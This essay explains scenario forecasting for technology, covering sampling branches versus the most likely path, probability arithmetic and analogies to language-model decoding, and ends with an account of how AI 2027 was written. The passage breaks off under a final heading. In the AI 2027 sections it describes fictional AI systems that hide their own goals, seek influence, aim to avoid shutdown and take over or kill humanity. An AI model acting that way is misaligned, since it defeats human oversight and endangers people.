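# Building long-range technology scenarios: sampling branches or tracing the most likely path

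## What a scenario forecast is and the choices its writer makes

A scenario describes how events could unfold from the present to a stated date. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and companies, governments and climate scientists later took up the practice. In the 2020s a small group of researchers applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Their best-known scenario is AI 2027, a narrative timeline in which AI systems surpass the best humans at every cognitive task.

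Definitions of a scenario differ, but Kosow and Gaßner reviewed the literature for the German Development Institute in *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (2008) and found that most authors require a scenario to describe both a future and the developments that lead to it. Without those developments, a picture of the world in 2040 is only what they call a "conceptual future". They also insist that a scenario is a construct, since its writer picks some factors, ignores others, and connects the chosen ones with assumptions that another writer could replace.

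### One development, written two ways

The main alternative is a point forecast, which has the form "event X will happen by date Y with probability P". Take a small invented example, an AI system that files tax returns. A point forecast could read:

> There is a 45% probability that, by 31 December 2028, the national tax authority will open a pilot in which an AI system files returns without a human signature.

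The same forecaster could write a scenario instead:

> In March 2027 a software firm releases an assistant that fills in tax returns, and an accountant signs each one. The tax authority audits 5,000 of these returns in the autumn and finds fewer errors than in returns that people prepared. Accountants' associations campaign against any further automation. In April 2028 the authority still opens a pilot, in which 20,000 households let the assistant file without an accountant.

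Anyone can check the point forecast on 1 January 2029. The quadratic score, a standard scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The point forecast scores 0.30 if the pilot has opened and 0.20 if it has not. The scenario explains why the authority would act, which the point forecast does not, and a reader can dispute each step in that explanation.

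This is roughly why Vipul Naik (2014), in his essay *Claim*, preferred scenarios for forecasting AI progress. He argued that a number from an expert who has not thought the matter through gives a false sense of precision, whereas a detailed scenario makes the expert work out how the parts fit together. He conceded that people can also get lost in the worlds they imagine.

Adding detail also makes a scenario more likely to be false. If the pilot opens in May, or with 30,000 households, the scenario as written is wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, described this trade-off in *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth having even when each is improbable, because they give people a definite hypothesis to work with.

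### The terms, on the same example

A simplified version of the tax story has two uncertain steps, the audit and the pilot. The forecaster puts the probability of a favourable audit at 70%. She gives the pilot a 60% chance if the audit is favourable and 10% if it is not. For the year in which the pilot opens, she puts 45% on 2028, 10% on 2029, 10% on 2030 and 35% on later years or never.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
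|---|---|---|
| Path | One complete sequence of events through time | A favourable audit, then a pilot |
| Branch | One of the possible outcomes at a point where a path can continue in several ways | A favourable audit, as against an unfavourable one |
| Conditional probability | The probability of an event given what has already happened on the path | 60% for a pilot after a favourable audit |
| Joint probability | The probability that all the events in question happen | 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% for a favourable audit and a pilot |
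| Ensemble | A collection of randomly drawn paths, for reading together | 100 paths, of which about 42 have a favourable audit and a pilot |
| Mode | The single most likely value | 2028, with 45% |
| Median | The value with half of the probability on each side | 2029, when the running total passes 50% |

Two audit results and two decisions make four paths, with joint probabilities of 42%, 28%, 3% and 27%. The point forecast of 45% is the sum of the two paths that contain a pilot, 42% and 3%. So the two formats can express the same beliefs. The point forecast adds up the probabilities of every path to the event, and the scenario follows one of those paths.

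Confusing the mode with the median can lead readers to misunderstand AI forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that when work on AI 2027 began, its timeline roughly matched the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years. That is a claim about the mode, so a reader who took the title to mean "even odds by 2027" would have misread it.

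### Three ways to build a scenario

To trace the most likely path, the writer asks at each step what is most probable given the story so far, writes it down and moves on. Kokotajlo used this method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued to 2026. At many points the result struck him as implausible, but he could think of nothing better. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been guessing at a plausible continuation of each year and was not confident that every item would come true. One author can do this alone, and the result is a single readable story, but it leaves out any event that is unlikely at each step.

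A writer who samples branches assigns each one a probability and lets random numbers decide what happens next. The tax story needs only two throws of a hundred-sided die. A first throw of 1 to 70 means a favourable audit. If the audit is unfavourable, the pilot opens only on a second throw of 1 to 10. In about three runs in a hundred, the audit goes badly and the pilot opens anyway, and the writer has to work out how that could happen, perhaps through a minister's promise or a shortage of inspectors. A single sampled path is not a best guess, so readers need an ensemble of paths. The writer has to estimate a probability for every branch and, in more elaborate versions such as cross-impact analysis, how each event changes the odds of the others.

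The remaining method is to write a contrasting scenario set, which is a few deliberately different scenarios, usually without probabilities. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two endings each. They are built on two uncertainties, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates it or many compete. There is a respectable argument for leaving out probabilities. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), an overview of the method with examples from climate, energy and law, points out that the price of electricity will almost certainly not follow any of the exact curves in a set of energy scenarios, so a probability for one curve means little. A handful of scenarios also rarely covers everything that could happen.

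### To predict, to explore, to recommend

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions with predictive, explorative and normative thinking. A writer may want to predict, explore or recommend, and a method that suits one of these purposes may not suit another.

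A set of contrasting scenarios without probabilities is of little use for prediction, because readers can't tell which scenario to expect and nobody can score the set's accuracy afterwards. The most likely path is poorly suited to exploring possible futures. A hospital planner who reads only the most likely scenario for next winter learns nothing about an epidemic that has a 5% chance of happening, even though she has to prepare for it.

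Scenarios that recommend a course of action need yet another test. *AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a world where the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. According to *AI 2040*, it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. The text is labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it would not be a forecasting error if governments did nothing of the kind. A critic should ask whether the plan would work and whether governments could carry it out. Probability still matters, because *AI 2040* also claims that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Kosow and Gaßner observe that normative scenarios seldom come with probabilities, because their writers assume that people can change the odds by acting. They add that strategists often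 combine explorative and normative scenarios in one project.

Researchers disagree about whether a prediction should count as a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues include predictions because many practitioners use the word that way, but admit that the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected.

### Origins

*Scenario planning*, an encyclopedia article, says most authors trace the method to Herman Kahn. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947 and worked on a kind of war that nobody had ever fought. In the 1950s he began to describe possible futures in stories, written as if by people living in them. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and extended the technique from war to society at large. Kahn's tradition was exploratory. In Hudson Institute's *The Use of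 Scenarios*, invented case histories make up for the shortage of real ones. The analyst follows events to the branching points where critical choices fall, and can then explore the branches. The text says a scenario is not a predictive device, and it warns writers against keeping to the most plausible or probable behaviour, because real events have often looked implausible beforehand and sometimes even afterwards.

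In France, Gaston Berger developed a similar method in the same years at the Centre d'Etudes Prospectives, which he founded, and named it "la prospective". *Scenario planning* reports that Berger wrote normative scenarios to guide public policy, so his work belongs with scenarios meant to recommend.

Royal Dutch Shell did most to bring scenarios into business. Kosow and Gaßner date the first corporate use, at Shell and General Electric, to the end of the 1960s, while *Scenario planning* starts its account of scenarios in practice with Pierre Wack's work at Shell in 1971. Many other large organisations adopted the technique after the 1973 oil shock disrupted long-range forecasts. By 1983, 68% of the large organisations in one survey used alternative scenarios. It is hard to say how much the technique helped them, because the evidence, as *Scenario planning* concedes, is anecdotal and comes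 mostly from Shell.

AI scenarios with specific dates came much later. In 2014 Naik knew of no formal scenario analysis of human-level AI that followed the standard pattern. In June 2021 Kokotajlo and Katja Grace ran a two-day online workshop for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. In the invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked people to write plausible future histories ("vignettes"), criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and revise. He also pointed beginners to a "random future generator", so the idea of letting chance choose already existed.

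*What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote for the workshop, appeared that August. In it, he remarked that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs forwards, and he tried to write forwards too. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was more exploratory. It aimed to check whether abstract views about AI, especially about extinction or safety, have a plausible concrete version. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of stories.

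### Time step and horizon

Before starting to write, the writer still has to choose how far ahead the scenario runs and how much time each step covers. Kosow and Gaßner picture the future as a funnel that widens with distance, because each uncertain factor has more room to vary. They find quantitative methods most useful over short and medium horizons, and qualitative description more useful over longer ones, where supposedly hard numbers lose their plausibility.

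A distant horizon also delays feedback, since nobody can wait a century to learn whether a scenario came true. Naik therefore proposed working in chunks of 10 to 15 years, with new scenarios branching from the end of each earlier one. The number of scenarios grows exponentially, with three branches at each step giving 9 after two chunks and 27 after three. Some merge, though, when slow progress followed by fast leads to the same place as fast progress followed by slow.

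Short time steps give the writer more to decide and more to revise. With monthly steps, she must decide whether the accountants campaign before or after the audit, which a writer working in decades can ignore. A dated chain of events is also hard to reschedule. Lifland told AXRP that shifting AI 2027 by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes even as its separate numerical forecasts developed.

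Writers with the same beliefs about the world can include different events if their scenarios use time steps of different lengths. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who goes month by month and always takes the likelier outcome never includes it. If the months are independent, the chance over a year is 31%, so a writer who goes year by year also leaves it out. The chance is 52% over two years and 97% over a decade, so a writer who uses steps of either length includes it. Lifland said that the right amount of strangeness depends on the level of abstraction, and that AI 2027 probably contained too little.

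## Probability theory: why the most likely path is not a typical one

In August 2026, Lifland gave AXRP the example of an event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A scenario writer who leaves it out of a given month is making the best available guess, which will be right 97% of the time. Lifland was worried about the combined effect of these guesses. The chance that the event never happens is 0.97²⁴ = 48% over two years and 0.97⁶⁰ = 16% over five. It should happen 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 times on average in five years, but a scenario written month by month in this way never includes it.

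The quiet path is still the most probable single path. A path where the event happens once, in month 17, has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97⁵⁹, or about 0.5%, which is 32 times lower than the quiet path's. But a single event could fall in any of the 60 months, so there are 60 such paths, and together they have a probability of 30%.

| Events in five years | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Probability of all these paths together |
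|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 1 | 60 | 0.50% | 29.8% |
| 2 | 1,770 | 0.015% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 34,220 | 0.0005% | 16.3% |
| 4 or more | All the rest | Lower still | 10.6% |

The likeliest number of events is one, and 84% of the probability belongs to paths with at least one.

With a single kind of event, the path where it never happens has a one-in-six chance. But a real scenario has to cover many kinds, such as a war, a court ruling, a theft of trade secrets or a bank failure. If there are ten independent kinds, each with a 3% chance of happening in any month, an average of 18 events will happen over five years. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will still include no events, and the chance of that path is about 1 in 86 million.

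All of this assumes the chance stays at 3% however long the quiet lasts, and it might not. Suppose the forecaster can't tell whether the risk is real, and thinks the monthly chance is equally likely to be 6% or zero. Her figure for the first month is still 3%, and she still expects 1.8 events in five years. But the chance of five quiet years is now 51%, because half of her probability is on a world where the event never happens. In that case, leaving the event out is reasonable even over five years.

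### The length of the step decides the story

The most likely path omits the event with yearly steps but includes it with two-year steps, because the chance of at least one event first passes 50% at 23 months. As a rule of thumb, an event with a monthly probability p becomes more likely than not after about 0.69/p months, which is 7 months for a 10% chance and 69 months for a 1% chance.

Short steps lead a writer to include too few events, and long steps too many. Over twenty years, a writer with one-year steps includes no events, although on average about six of those years would have one. A writer with two-year steps includes at least one event in all ten steps, although on average about five would have none. No step length fixes this, because the error comes from taking the likelier branch every time, and the finished story doesn't show whether that branch had a 52% or a 97% chance.

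### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

*Inference 1* (2025), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides on how language models generate text, illustrates the general result with a coin that lands tails 60% of the time. If the coin is tossed 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 tails, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 tails and 40 heads is 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 tails. A typical run therefore has about 60 tails, and 97% of runs have between 50 and 70.

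Information theorists describe this with a measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. In base 2 the unit is the bit. Tails carries 0.74 bits of surprise and heads, being rarer, 1.32. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.97 bits per toss, and this average is the coin's entropy. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the standard definition of the typical set, which is the set of all sequences whose average surprise per symbol is close to the entropy:

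|−(1/T) log₂ p(y) − H| < ε

Here T is the length of the sequence y, p(y) is its probability, H is the entropy per toss, and ε is a small margin. With a margin of 0.05 bits, the typical set for 100 tosses contains every sequence with 52 to 68 tails and holds about 92% of the probability. With the same margin, the typical set for 1,000 tosses holds more than 99.99%. The sequence of 100 tails is outside the typical set because its average surprise is only 0.74 bits per toss, which is below H by more than the margin.

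Lifland's example works the same way. A month with the event carries 5.06 bits of surprise and a quiet month 0.04, so the expected total over five years is about 11.7 bits. The quiet path has 2.6 bits, a path with one event 7.7, and a path with two events 12.7. If a writer wants one path that is typical under her own probabilities, a path with two events is the closest match, and a path with one is fairly close.

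The theorem that the typical set ends up with nearly all the probability doesn't strictly apply to history. It requires a process whose rules stay the same over time ("stationary") and whose long-run statistics show up in any single long sample ("ergodic"). Forecasters of AI often expect the odds to shift from year to year, so the first condition fails. The second fails if a path can reach a state it never leaves. Meister and colleagues point out that a text has such a state, its end marker. In a history of technology, it could be human extinction or a permanent ban. The practical check still works, though. A writer can add up the probabilities of all the surprises she considered and compare the total with the number of surprises she put in the story.

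### The same problem in text generation

Engineers who build text generators have run into this problem. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. A scenario has the same structure, with events in place of words. So the engineer, like the scenario writer, has to choose between taking the most likely word at each step, searching for the most likely whole text, and drawing words at random.

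Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a tutorial from a company that hosts AI models, tries these methods on GPT-2, an early language model, starting from the words "I enjoy walking with my cute dog". When the program takes the likeliest word each time, the model adds a doubt about ever being able to walk the dog again, then repeats that sentence until it reaches the output limit. When the program draws every word at random, the repetition stops but the text no longer makes much sense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reports more generally that methods that search for high probability produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop.

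The most extreme example comes from machine translation. Meister and colleagues cite an experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) in which the most probable translation was usually the empty string, the equivalent of a scenario in which nothing happens.

Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the models or their training. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search instead. They found that random samples from translation models matched human translations well in length and word patterns, while translations found by searching for high probability differed more. They argued that the most likely translations hold so little of the total probability that the top one is "essentially arbitrary". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but looks for a different cause of the bad results. That seems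 right, because a randomly drawn translation usually has an even lower probability than the top one, so low probability can't be the whole explanation. In later slides, Eikema called the cause unclear and noted that recent large models still had the problem.

Meister and colleagues proposed a fix called locally typical sampling. At each step, the program calculates the expected surprise of the next word. It ranks the possible words by how close their surprise is to that figure, keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and draws one at random. In tests on summaries and short stories, the text was competitive in quality with that from two standard sampling methods and had fewer repetitions.

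A scenario writer shouldn't copy this procedure. In Lifland's example, the expected surprise is 0.19 bits a month. The quiet month's surprise of 0.04 bits is much closer to that than the event's 5.06, so the procedure discards the event every month and produces the quiet path again unless the chosen share is above 97%. Engineers cut off rare words because a language model's estimates for them are unreliable and a single absurd word can spoil a text. But people often write forecasts because of the rare events. A forecaster's estimates for those events may be unreliable too, but that is a reason to work harder on the estimates.

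The parallel is also limited as evidence because these experiments measured whether text reads well or resembles human text, and did not involve forecasting. They do confirm that, as with the coin, the most likely path is not a typical one in a system with thousands of branches at every step, where each choice changes the odds of the next.

### Choosing well at each step can miss the best whole path

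In the examples so far, choosing the most likely outcome at each step also gives the most likely whole path, because the odds of the coin and the 3% event don't depend on what came before. When the odds depend on earlier events, this method can miss the most likely path.

Suppose the tax authority in the earlier example has run its pilot for a year. There is a 60% chance that it extends the pilot and a 40% chance that it ends it. An extension is equally likely to go to pensioners, students, nurses or shop workers. If the authority ends the pilot, there is a 90% chance that it returns to the accountant's signature.

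| First step | Second step | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the pilot (60%) | One of four groups (25% each) | 15% for each group |
| Ends the pilot (40%) | Returns to the signature (90%) | 36% |
| Ends the pilot (40%) | Does something else (10%) | 4% |

A writer who works forwards picks the extension, then has to choose among four equal groups, and ends with a path that has a probability of 15%. The most probable whole path is the return to the signature, at 36%. She missed it because she dropped the 40% branch before checking how predictable the next step was. Hugging Face illustrates the same problem with words. Choosing step by step produces "The nice woman", which has a probability of 0.20, while "The dog has" has a probability of 0.36.

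The usual remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial paths at each step and compares them at the end. A writer could do the same with two or three parallel drafts. This reduces the risk of missing a better path but doesn't remove it. According to *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), beam search often fails to find the most probable output. Very wide searches can find more probable texts, but according to CMU's slides, those texts can do worse on the actual task.

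In the tax story, even a perfect search for the most likely path would mislead, because that path has the pilot ending, while there is a 60% chance that the authority extends it. To find the chance of an extension, one has to add up the probabilities of all the paths that contain it. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, by Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, studies questions of this kind, such as how likely an event is within the next K steps. The number of paths grows quickly, and three branches at each of ten steps already make 59,049. Adding up only the likeliest paths gives a lower bound, which can be far below the true probability. In the tax story, the likeliest path with an extension accounts for only 15 of the 60 percentage points. Boyd and colleagues got their best results by adding up the likeliest paths exactly and estimating the rest from random draws.

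### Splitting and merging branches

The 36% path came first partly because of how the writer labelled the outcomes, and different labels can change the ranking even though the authority's behaviour stays the same. If she treats "extends the pilot" as a single outcome and doesn't ask which group is next, it is the most likely outcome, at 60%. If she distinguishes three equally likely dates for the return to the signature, each of those paths has a probability of 12%, and an extension to any one of the four groups is more likely, at 15%.

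CMU's slides show the same effect with six possible sentences about a cat. "The cat sat down" is the most probable, at 30%, but three of the others all mean that the cat left, and their combined probability is 60%.

This probably pushes scenarios towards the status quo. "No treaty" is a single outcome, while a treaty could cover chips, weapons or inspections and have two signatories or twenty. If a writer lists each possible treaty separately, "no treaty" may be the most likely entry even if she thinks a treaty of some kind is more likely than not.

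Random draws don't depend on the labels in this way. However finely the writer divides the 60% branch, about 60 draws in 100 end in an extension. A writer who wants a single story could adapt minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz recommend. This method picks the output that agrees best, on average, with everything the model might produce. She would draw an ensemble of paths and publish the one most similar to all the others. She would still have to decide what counts as similar, which would bring back some of the arbitrariness, but the choice would be explicit.

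### Dates: mode, median and mean

The most likely date has a similar weakness. In Lifland's example, the most likely month for the first event is month one, with a probability of 3%. Month two has only 2.9%, because the event can first happen then only if it did not happen in month one, and the probability keeps falling after that. A writer who has decided to include the event and gives it its most likely date would therefore place it in month one, even though the median is month 23 and the mean is about 33 months.

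Forecasts of when a technology will arrive often have a peak a few years out and a long tail of late dates. A common way to describe them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait can't be negative but can be very long. With a median of 5 years and a spread (sigma) of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, the mode is 5 × e^(−0.64) = 2.6 years and the mean is 5 × e^(0.32) = 6.9 years. Counted from January 2027, the mode falls in 2029, the median in January 2032 and the mean in late 2033.

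| Measure | Waiting time | Date | Chance that the technology arrives earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.6 years | August 2029 | 21% |
| Median | 5 years | January 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.9 years | November 2033 | 66% |

A writer who sets her story in 2029 has chosen the most likely year, but that year has only about 14% of the probability, and the technology has a 79% chance of arriving later than the mode. The mode also depends on the scale, much as the most likely branch depends on the labels. On a logarithmic time axis, the same distribution peaks at 5 years. The median is 5 years on both axes, which is a good reason to prefer it for a headline.

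The gap grows when a scenario has stages that must follow one another, such as invention, production and adoption. If there are three stages, each with the distribution above, the modes add up to 7.9 years, but the mean of the total is 20.7 years. The mean of the total is always the sum of the stages' means, even if a delay in one stage makes delays in the next more likely, but modes and medians of skewed distributions generally can't be added this way.

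Jørgensen's *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates* gives an example from software development. Each of ten tasks most likely takes 15 hours but can take 40 or 50, so the mean is 20. The ten most likely values add up to 150 hours, but the most likely total is about 200, and there is a 99% chance that the work takes longer than 150. The mistake is apparently common. Of the 44 software companies that gave Jørgensen estimates, 32 added up either "most likely" values or single figures of an unspecified kind, and only two added up means. This differs from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, because it arises even if every estimate is accurate.

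Costs behave the same way as dates. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example of 32 unmanned aircraft. The most likely costs of the parts add up to $2.47 billion. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random cost for every part and repeats this thousands of times, put the median total at $2.61 billion and the chance of staying within $2.47 billion at only about 15%. Almost all of the gap comes from the software, which could cost about $3 million less per aircraft than its most likely figure, or $17 million more.

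A simulation can also be too pessimistic. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas that was due for completion in August 2011. GAO's simulation put the median completion date at 1 March 2012 and gave less than a 1% chance of completion by 20 October 2011. The hospital was completed on 14 December 2011, later than required but among the earliest 10% of the simulated dates. One building can't settle whether the method is sound, but it is a reminder that the output depends on the risks people enter.

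How the stages connect also matters. If a technology needs three independent breakthroughs, and each has a 50% chance of happening by 2032, the chance of having all three by then is 12.5%. A story that gives each breakthrough its median date would be far too early. If any one of the three would be enough, the chance is 87.5%, and the same dates would be too late. So "technology takes longer than the sum of its most likely stages" is a sound rule for a chain of stages, but not when any one of several routes would be enough.

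### What every added detail costs

Adding a detail to a story multiplies the story's probability by the probability of that detail given the rest of the story. That factor is never greater than 1, so an added detail can't make the story more probable. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy have found that people often judge as if it could. If each detail has a 90% chance given those before it, a story with ten details has a 35% chance of being true in full, one with twenty has a 12% chance, and one with fifty has a 0.5% chance.

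Many details in a scenario are much less than 90% likely. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team made itself commit to one specific answer about the AI systems' goals, and he recalled giving that answer a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Three independent details at 20% each would bring a story's probability below 1%.

Critics of a scenario can misuse this rule by forgetting that the factors have to be conditional probabilities. Suppose five developments each have a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. But if they tend to come together, so that each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is 33%. In that second case, a critic who multiplied the five separate figures would dismiss a fairly likely story.

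Readers can also misread the final product, which is the probability that every detail of the story comes true. For most purposes they need the probability of something broadly like the story, which can be many times higher. A ministry that used the tax story to prepare for a pilot, for example, loses very little if the pilot opens two months late. The writer could state this broader probability and list the details she would not defend.

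### When the most likely path is good enough

The most likely path is a fair forecast as long as its joint probability stays above 50%, because all the other paths, even combined, are then less probable. How long this lasts depends on the probability of the most likely branch at each step. At 95% per step it lasts for 13 steps, at 90% for 6, and at 60% for only one.

Results from text generation give some support for this. According to Hugging Face, searching for high-probability text can work very well in translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, but does worse in open-ended tasks such as stories. Meister and colleagues add that when a model puts most of its probability on a few words, those words are usually also the typical ones. A scenario covering the next two quarters for a product that already has a release date and a factory is more like a translation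 than a story.

By the 50% standard, Lifland's month-by-month writer has a defensible forecast for 22 months, but for only two months if she has to follow ten independent risks of 3% each.

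## How most likely narratives about AI are written

The best-known narratives about AI cover five years or more, far longer than a single path can stay at least 50% likely, as their writers know. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo said the chance of his team's scenario coming true to the letter was "extremely small". He and his co-authors have described what they aimed for instead and how they worked.

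### One year at a time

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, treating each finished year as fact when he wrote the next. He tried to make the story as realistic as he could, so that he knew of no other story that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible. A story can meet this standard even if every detail is improbable, as long as the writer can't think of a better alternative. Kokotajlo held critics to the same standard, saying that anyone who wanted to count the story's errors against him should produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

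He started from trends where he could. For the cost of training a large model, he adjusted a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In his version of 2025, better methods have cut the computation needed tenfold since 2020, and better hardware has cut the price of computation tenfold, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. He thought this progress would be about 50% faster than Cotra expected, but that companies would be a little less willing to spend. He admitted that he made up much of the rest, repeatedly asking himself what would really happen.

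Working forwards led him to an AI takeover he had not planned. In a later comment on the story, he said that his median for AI timelines had been about 2029 when he wrote it. But his fictional world looked ready for a takeover by the end of 2026, so the takeover happens in his unfinished draft of 2027. He found it difficult and confusing to write about, published the chapters he had, and never finished the rest. He suspected that many readers who expected such AI to be more than 20 years away had thought the story was about right without noticing that it was leading to a takeover.

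The two-year gap raises doubts about the method. Writing out the details may have shown Kokotajlo that his trends implied an earlier date than he had thought. But a writer who gives each stage its most likely duration will also tend to predict a date that is too early, for the same reason the software companies' estimates failed. Kokotajlo's comment doesn't settle which of these happened.

### Drafting AI 2027

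The AI 2027 team used the same method with far more labour. Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the 2021 story took him two months of half-time work. In an interview, he estimated that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work, though elsewhere in the same interview he said it took them a year.

In the story, a fictional US company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that automate coding and then AI research itself. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of its leading model, the numbers that a competitor needs to run a copy. By autumn, researchers at OpenBrain see signs that their newest system is working against them. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months, and humans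 stay in control.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the result and did it again. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Kokotajlo dates the draft that became the published text to December 2024. At the end of that month the team sent it out for its largest round of comments, and more than 100 people replied. Over the next few months the team worked through the comments while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. It appeared in April 2025.

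Starting again from scratch helps with a weakness of the 2021 method, in which a writer who only works forwards is stuck with an early choice that turns out badly. This team could revise the opening after seeing where it led. The authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and there is no reason to doubt them, but they wrote the second attempt knowing how the first had turned out, and such knowledge always has some influence on a new draft.

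They were also much more confident in some parts of the story than in others. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI systems speed up AI research, so progress outpaces those trends, and they warn that this is much harder to predict. They compare predicting what happens by October 2027 to guessing the moves of a far better chess player.

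When the AI Futures Project team reached the stranger parts of 2027 in their scenario, they stopped writing and played war games. The project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027, just after a US company has built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that date because it was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most games end with superintelligence. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

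The team ran about 25 such exercises before publication. Kokotajlo said they had considered using one game unchanged as the story, but they wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games. This was probably the closest they came to publishing a path they hadn't chosen step by step. The game still would not have been a sampled path in the strict sense, because nobody had assigned probabilities to the players' moves. People who sign up to play through a crisis may also produce more drama than real officials would.

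### The likely parts and the invented parts

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to choose the most likely option for the most important points, and he named timing, misalignment (AIs having goals their makers did not intend) and government involvement. For less important points, they filled in details they knew were improbable. The table combines his account with Kokotajlo's and with notes in the scenario.

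| Element | What happens in the story | How the team regarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Year | AI automates essentially all human work on AI in 2027 | Close to the most likely single year |
| Pace | AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans within 2027 | Roughly the median, but up to about five times slower or faster is plausible |
| Misalignment | The AIs develop goals of their own and hide them | Most likely |
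| Government | Officials join the company's management on an oversight committee | Most likely in outline |
| The AIs' exact goals | To continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown | Perhaps 10% or 20% |
| US election of 2028 | Vice President Vance wins | A best guess, with no confidence even that he runs |

Nobody knows what goals the AIs would have, so the team listed hypotheses, which they later published as a supplement, and used the one they thought most likely in the story. In this hypothesis, an AI learns in training to pursue things that are useful for almost any task, such as information and influence, and eventually wants them for their own sake.

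The authors had more trouble with politics. They thought the first draft needed to name a winner of the 2024 presidential election, until they realised that the vote would be over before they published. As Kokotajlo remembers it, an earlier draft also had SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, become law as part of the most likely path. The bill failed while they were still writing, and the published version has no meaningful regulation.

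*AI 2027* avoids another guess by inventing a company, OpenBrain. The stated reason is to avoid singling out a real company, but the choice also makes the story more probable, because it merges the branches for several plausible leaders into one. *AI 2027* could have been just as vague about the AIs' goals, for instance by saying only that the AIs cared about something other than human welfare. It describes specific goals instead, explaining that much of the project's value would be lost if it fell back on abstract claims whenever the story became hard to imagine. That seems a fair way to decide where to be specific, because the reader learns little from the company's name and quite a lot from seeing how one particular set of goals plays out.

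Lifland admitted the team never worked out exactly how to balance detail, plausibility and the risk of a story in which too little happens. He said that maybe they "should have sampled more crazy things happening".

He also noted that critics can call each drastic event absurd, and they will probably be right that this exact event won't happen. Hardly anyone will complain that a specific coup is missing from the story. An author who publishes a single path and cares about its reception therefore has a reason to keep it calm, apart from the arithmetic.

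### Why there are two endings

The team first finished the ending in which the race continues, which they considered the more likely of the two. For the other, they went back to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely have to happen for humans to remain in control. This differs from writing forwards because the author fixes the outcome and looks for the most plausible route to it.

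Lifland said the team wrote two endings to show which decisions separate success from failure, to avoid looking more confident than they were, and to reach a wider audience. He agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the hopeful ending. The scenario includes a statement that it is not a recommendation and that the team disagrees with many of the choices people make in both endings.

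### What the writers say they gained

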